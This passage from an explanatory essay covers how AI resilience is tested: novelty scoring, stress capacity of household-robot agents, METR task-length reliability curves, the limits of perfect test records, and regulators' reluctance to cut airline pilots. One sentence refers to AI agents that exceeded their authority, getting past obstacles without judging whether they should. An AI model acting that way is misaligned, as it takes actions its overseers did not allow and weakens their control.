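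People usually did both well in the study by Gamage and colleagues. The 47 participants detected almost all the changes, usually in the first puzzle where each one occurred. The main exception was a slightly stronger upward push from the air. Some players missed it but adjusted their aim anyway.

A score can also reward an agent for recognizing that it should stop. In a simulated military mission described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent gets 1 point if it identifies the novelty and completes the mission, 0.5 if it identifies the novelty and aborts, and 0 if it fails. An agent that maximizes its expected score should continue whenever its chance of success is above 50 percent. That is too low for work in which failure kills people. If failure cost f points, the agent should continue only when

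p > (0.5 + f) / (1 + f).

When f is 4, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Choosing f means judging how bad failure is, and a test designer makes that judgment even by setting f to zero.

Even hidden novelties are limited to what an evaluator thought of. Every Monopoly trial in SAIL-ON contained exactly one novelty, whereas an operator may work for years without meeting any. False alarms would therefore be a much larger problem in practice. The tests also lose value with use. The SAIL-ON evaluators periodically released small sets of old novelties to help the teams, and Kim warns that the 108 tasks in the robot study can't serve as a fresh test after further tuning.

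### How much stress a system can take

Another kind of test increases the difficulty until the system no longer performs acceptably. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) does this with ten AI agent systems that move and handle objects in a simulated home. The researchers disturbed 400 household tasks at stress levels from 0 to 1, for example by rewording an instruction or changing the state of an object.

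At each level λ, they compared five quantities with minimum standards: progress, completion, the extra effort needed to recover, the consistency of the agent's behavior, and violations of constraints. Each comparison gives a ratio that is 1 when the agent exactly meets the standard and higher when it does better. If r₁ to r_K are the K lowest ratios, the margin is

M(λ) = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K − 1.

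The stress capacity is the highest λ at which M is still at least zero.

| Agent system | Success rate | Cost of recovery | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8 percent | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3 percent | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7 percent | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8 percent | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2 percent | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL, Reflexion and SMART-LLM have nearly the same success rate, but CoPAL tolerates about twice as much stress as SMART-LLM. As with the two dispatch centers, the difference appears only when the load increases. CycleVLA also has a high stress capacity but completes fewer than a quarter of its tasks, so stress capacity isn't a substitute for the success rate.

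Improving one property can make another worse. When the researchers modified an agent to cope better with high stress, its completion score rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but the cost of recovery rose from 37 to 100. The original agent might be better in an emergency with little time.

The average in the formula can hide a serious failure. Suppose K is 2 and the agent violates constraints 25 percent more than the standard allows, which gives a ratio of 0.8. If its next-lowest ratio is 1.3, M is 0.05 and the performance counts as acceptable. In safety-critical work, a system should have to meet each safety standard separately. The researchers do use a stricter check of this kind for individual runs.

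Unlike an ordinary success rate, stress capacity shows how an agent's performance declines under particular disturbances. But the researchers chose those disturbances in advance. An agent that copes with misplaced cups at a stress level of 0.85 might still fail completely during a gas leak, which it probably has no sensor to detect.

### Occasional success and routine reliability

An agent that sometimes solves a very hard problem may still fail at easy ones. METR measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. In 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people about an hour, but reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Newer models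 can do much longer tasks, but the example shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably.

METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k the steepness of the decline. An h of 60 minutes and a success rate of 80 percent at 15 minutes give k = 1.

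| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 hours |
| 50 percent | 1 hour |
| 80 percent | 15 minutes |
| 99 percent | 36 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 3.6 seconds |

On this curve, an agent that solves 20 percent of four-hour tasks also fails 20 percent of 15-minute tasks. If its failures are independent, it has only an 11 percent chance of completing ten 15-minute tasks without a failure. The last two rows go far beyond what these measurements can support, because a few ambiguous or faulty tasks would distort the results. They still illustrate why a record of impressive successes is weak evidence of whether someone can rely on an agent thousands of times a day.

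Such an agent would be a poor choice for running the plant on ordinary days because it is unreliable at routine work, but it could still be useful in an emergency. When nobody else has a solution, a 20 percent chance of finding one is valuable, provided a person can check the proposal before acting on it.

### What a perfect test record proves

Even a system that never fails a test may have a considerable failure rate. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

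(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

when n is large. After 1,000 perfect trials, the failure rate could still be 0.3 percent.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an automated aircraft has no more than one fatal accident in ten million flights. The manufacturer would need about 30 million flights without a fatal accident. A fleet making 2,000 flights a day would take 41 years to complete them, and an important software change could make the earlier flights poor evidence about the new version. If the system keeps learning, it is hard even to decide which flights to count together.

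Simulations can run much faster, but thousands of runs with slightly different winds are not thousands of independent tests of judgment. If an agent handled 45 hidden novelties without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as 6.4 percent for novelties drawn in the same way. The calculation gives no bound for events that resemble none of them.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aviation regulators have had to make decisions without such evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two proposals for large airliners that now need two pilots. The first would let one pilot rest during cruise while the other stayed alone at the controls. The second would put only one pilot on board, leaving the aircraft's automation as the only immediate help if that pilot fell ill.

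In 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to that of two-pilot crews "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" even for the more limited proposal. Dutch and German aerospace research centers produced the risk assessment, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the main risks included incapacitation, fatigue, and the lack of a colleague to check the pilot's actions.

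EASA concluded that evidence is missing, which doesn't establish that flying with fewer pilots must be more dangerous. The burden of proof stays with those who want to remove a pilot. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before recommending the change. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits with systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and recognize security threats before it reconsiders. The agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

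These systems would cover known risks. A health monitor can detect that a pilot has collapsed, but it can't supply the second pair of hands that United 232 needed to work its throttles. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The federation has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its argument still deserves consideration because EASA's own study couldn't show that automation can safely make up for a missing pilot.

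On September 28, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. According to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, when flown by one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of related Citations certified under different rules. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a second pilot, because both groups had only one and the aircraft differ. The FAA also found incomplete and falsified training records, so poor compliance may explain some of the difference.

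EASA hasn't ruled out more AI in cockpits. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for different uses of AI in aviation. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act similarly doesn't prohibit full automation in critical infrastructure, but it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, including, where appropriate, limits that the system can't override. Even if such rules ensure that a person can intervene, that person may not know what to do.

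### Can machines acquire this capacity?

Some researchers expect machines to become resilient as their general abilities improve. On this view, designers don't have to foresee a robot's broken leg if the controller has learned to work out what any robot body can do. LocoFormer supports this for walking, and the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores supports it for unfamiliar games. Liu and colleagues believe the LocoFormer method could also work for other robotic skills, especially those engineers can simulate on a large scale.

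The evidence that AI systems can adapt is strongest where the goal stays fixed and the system quickly learns whether it is succeeding. A robot that has lost a leg still has to walk, and it can measure its speed. In many emergencies, it is unclear what the goal should be. The agents that exceeded their authority show that a system can find a way past an obstacle without judging correctly whether to take it. Greater general ability may improve that judgment too, but success at walking or games is not evidence that it has.

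Sharma and Pursiainen take the opposite view, arguing that only a combination of people and machines can be resilient. They say AI systems handle uncertainty that they can represent statistically, but a crisis in connected infrastructure may go beyond what any model built beforehand covers. They would let machines balance a power grid automatically within milliseconds, but a person would have to approve restoring service, and people would set the goals and limits in a crisis. Woods also attributes resilient performance in complex systems to people, but adds that it requires investment before the event.

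This fits the cases in which people found responses no designer had planned. But Sharma and Pursiainen don't test their claim that AI will keep handling truly new situations poorly, and LocoFormer already handles kinds of damage that weren't in its training. Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human judgment. Putting a person in command helps only if that person has time, useful information and enough recent practice, and automation may have reduced that practice.

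Even if a machine has this capacity, nobody can guarantee it in advance, because a certificate covers only specified conditions and an unforeseen event is not among them. The 3/n bound leads to the same conclusion for a test record. This objection also applies to people. Regulators license pilots on the basis of training, tests and supervised experience, without proof that they could land an aircraft with damage nobody has imagined.

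Regulators could treat machines similarly, extending their authority gradually as they pass new tests and gain experience alongside people. Regulators would still have reason to demand more evidence about software than about an individual pilot, because all the aircraft running the same software could fail in the same way. Pilots have different habits and experience, so another pilot may cope with a situation that one mishandles.
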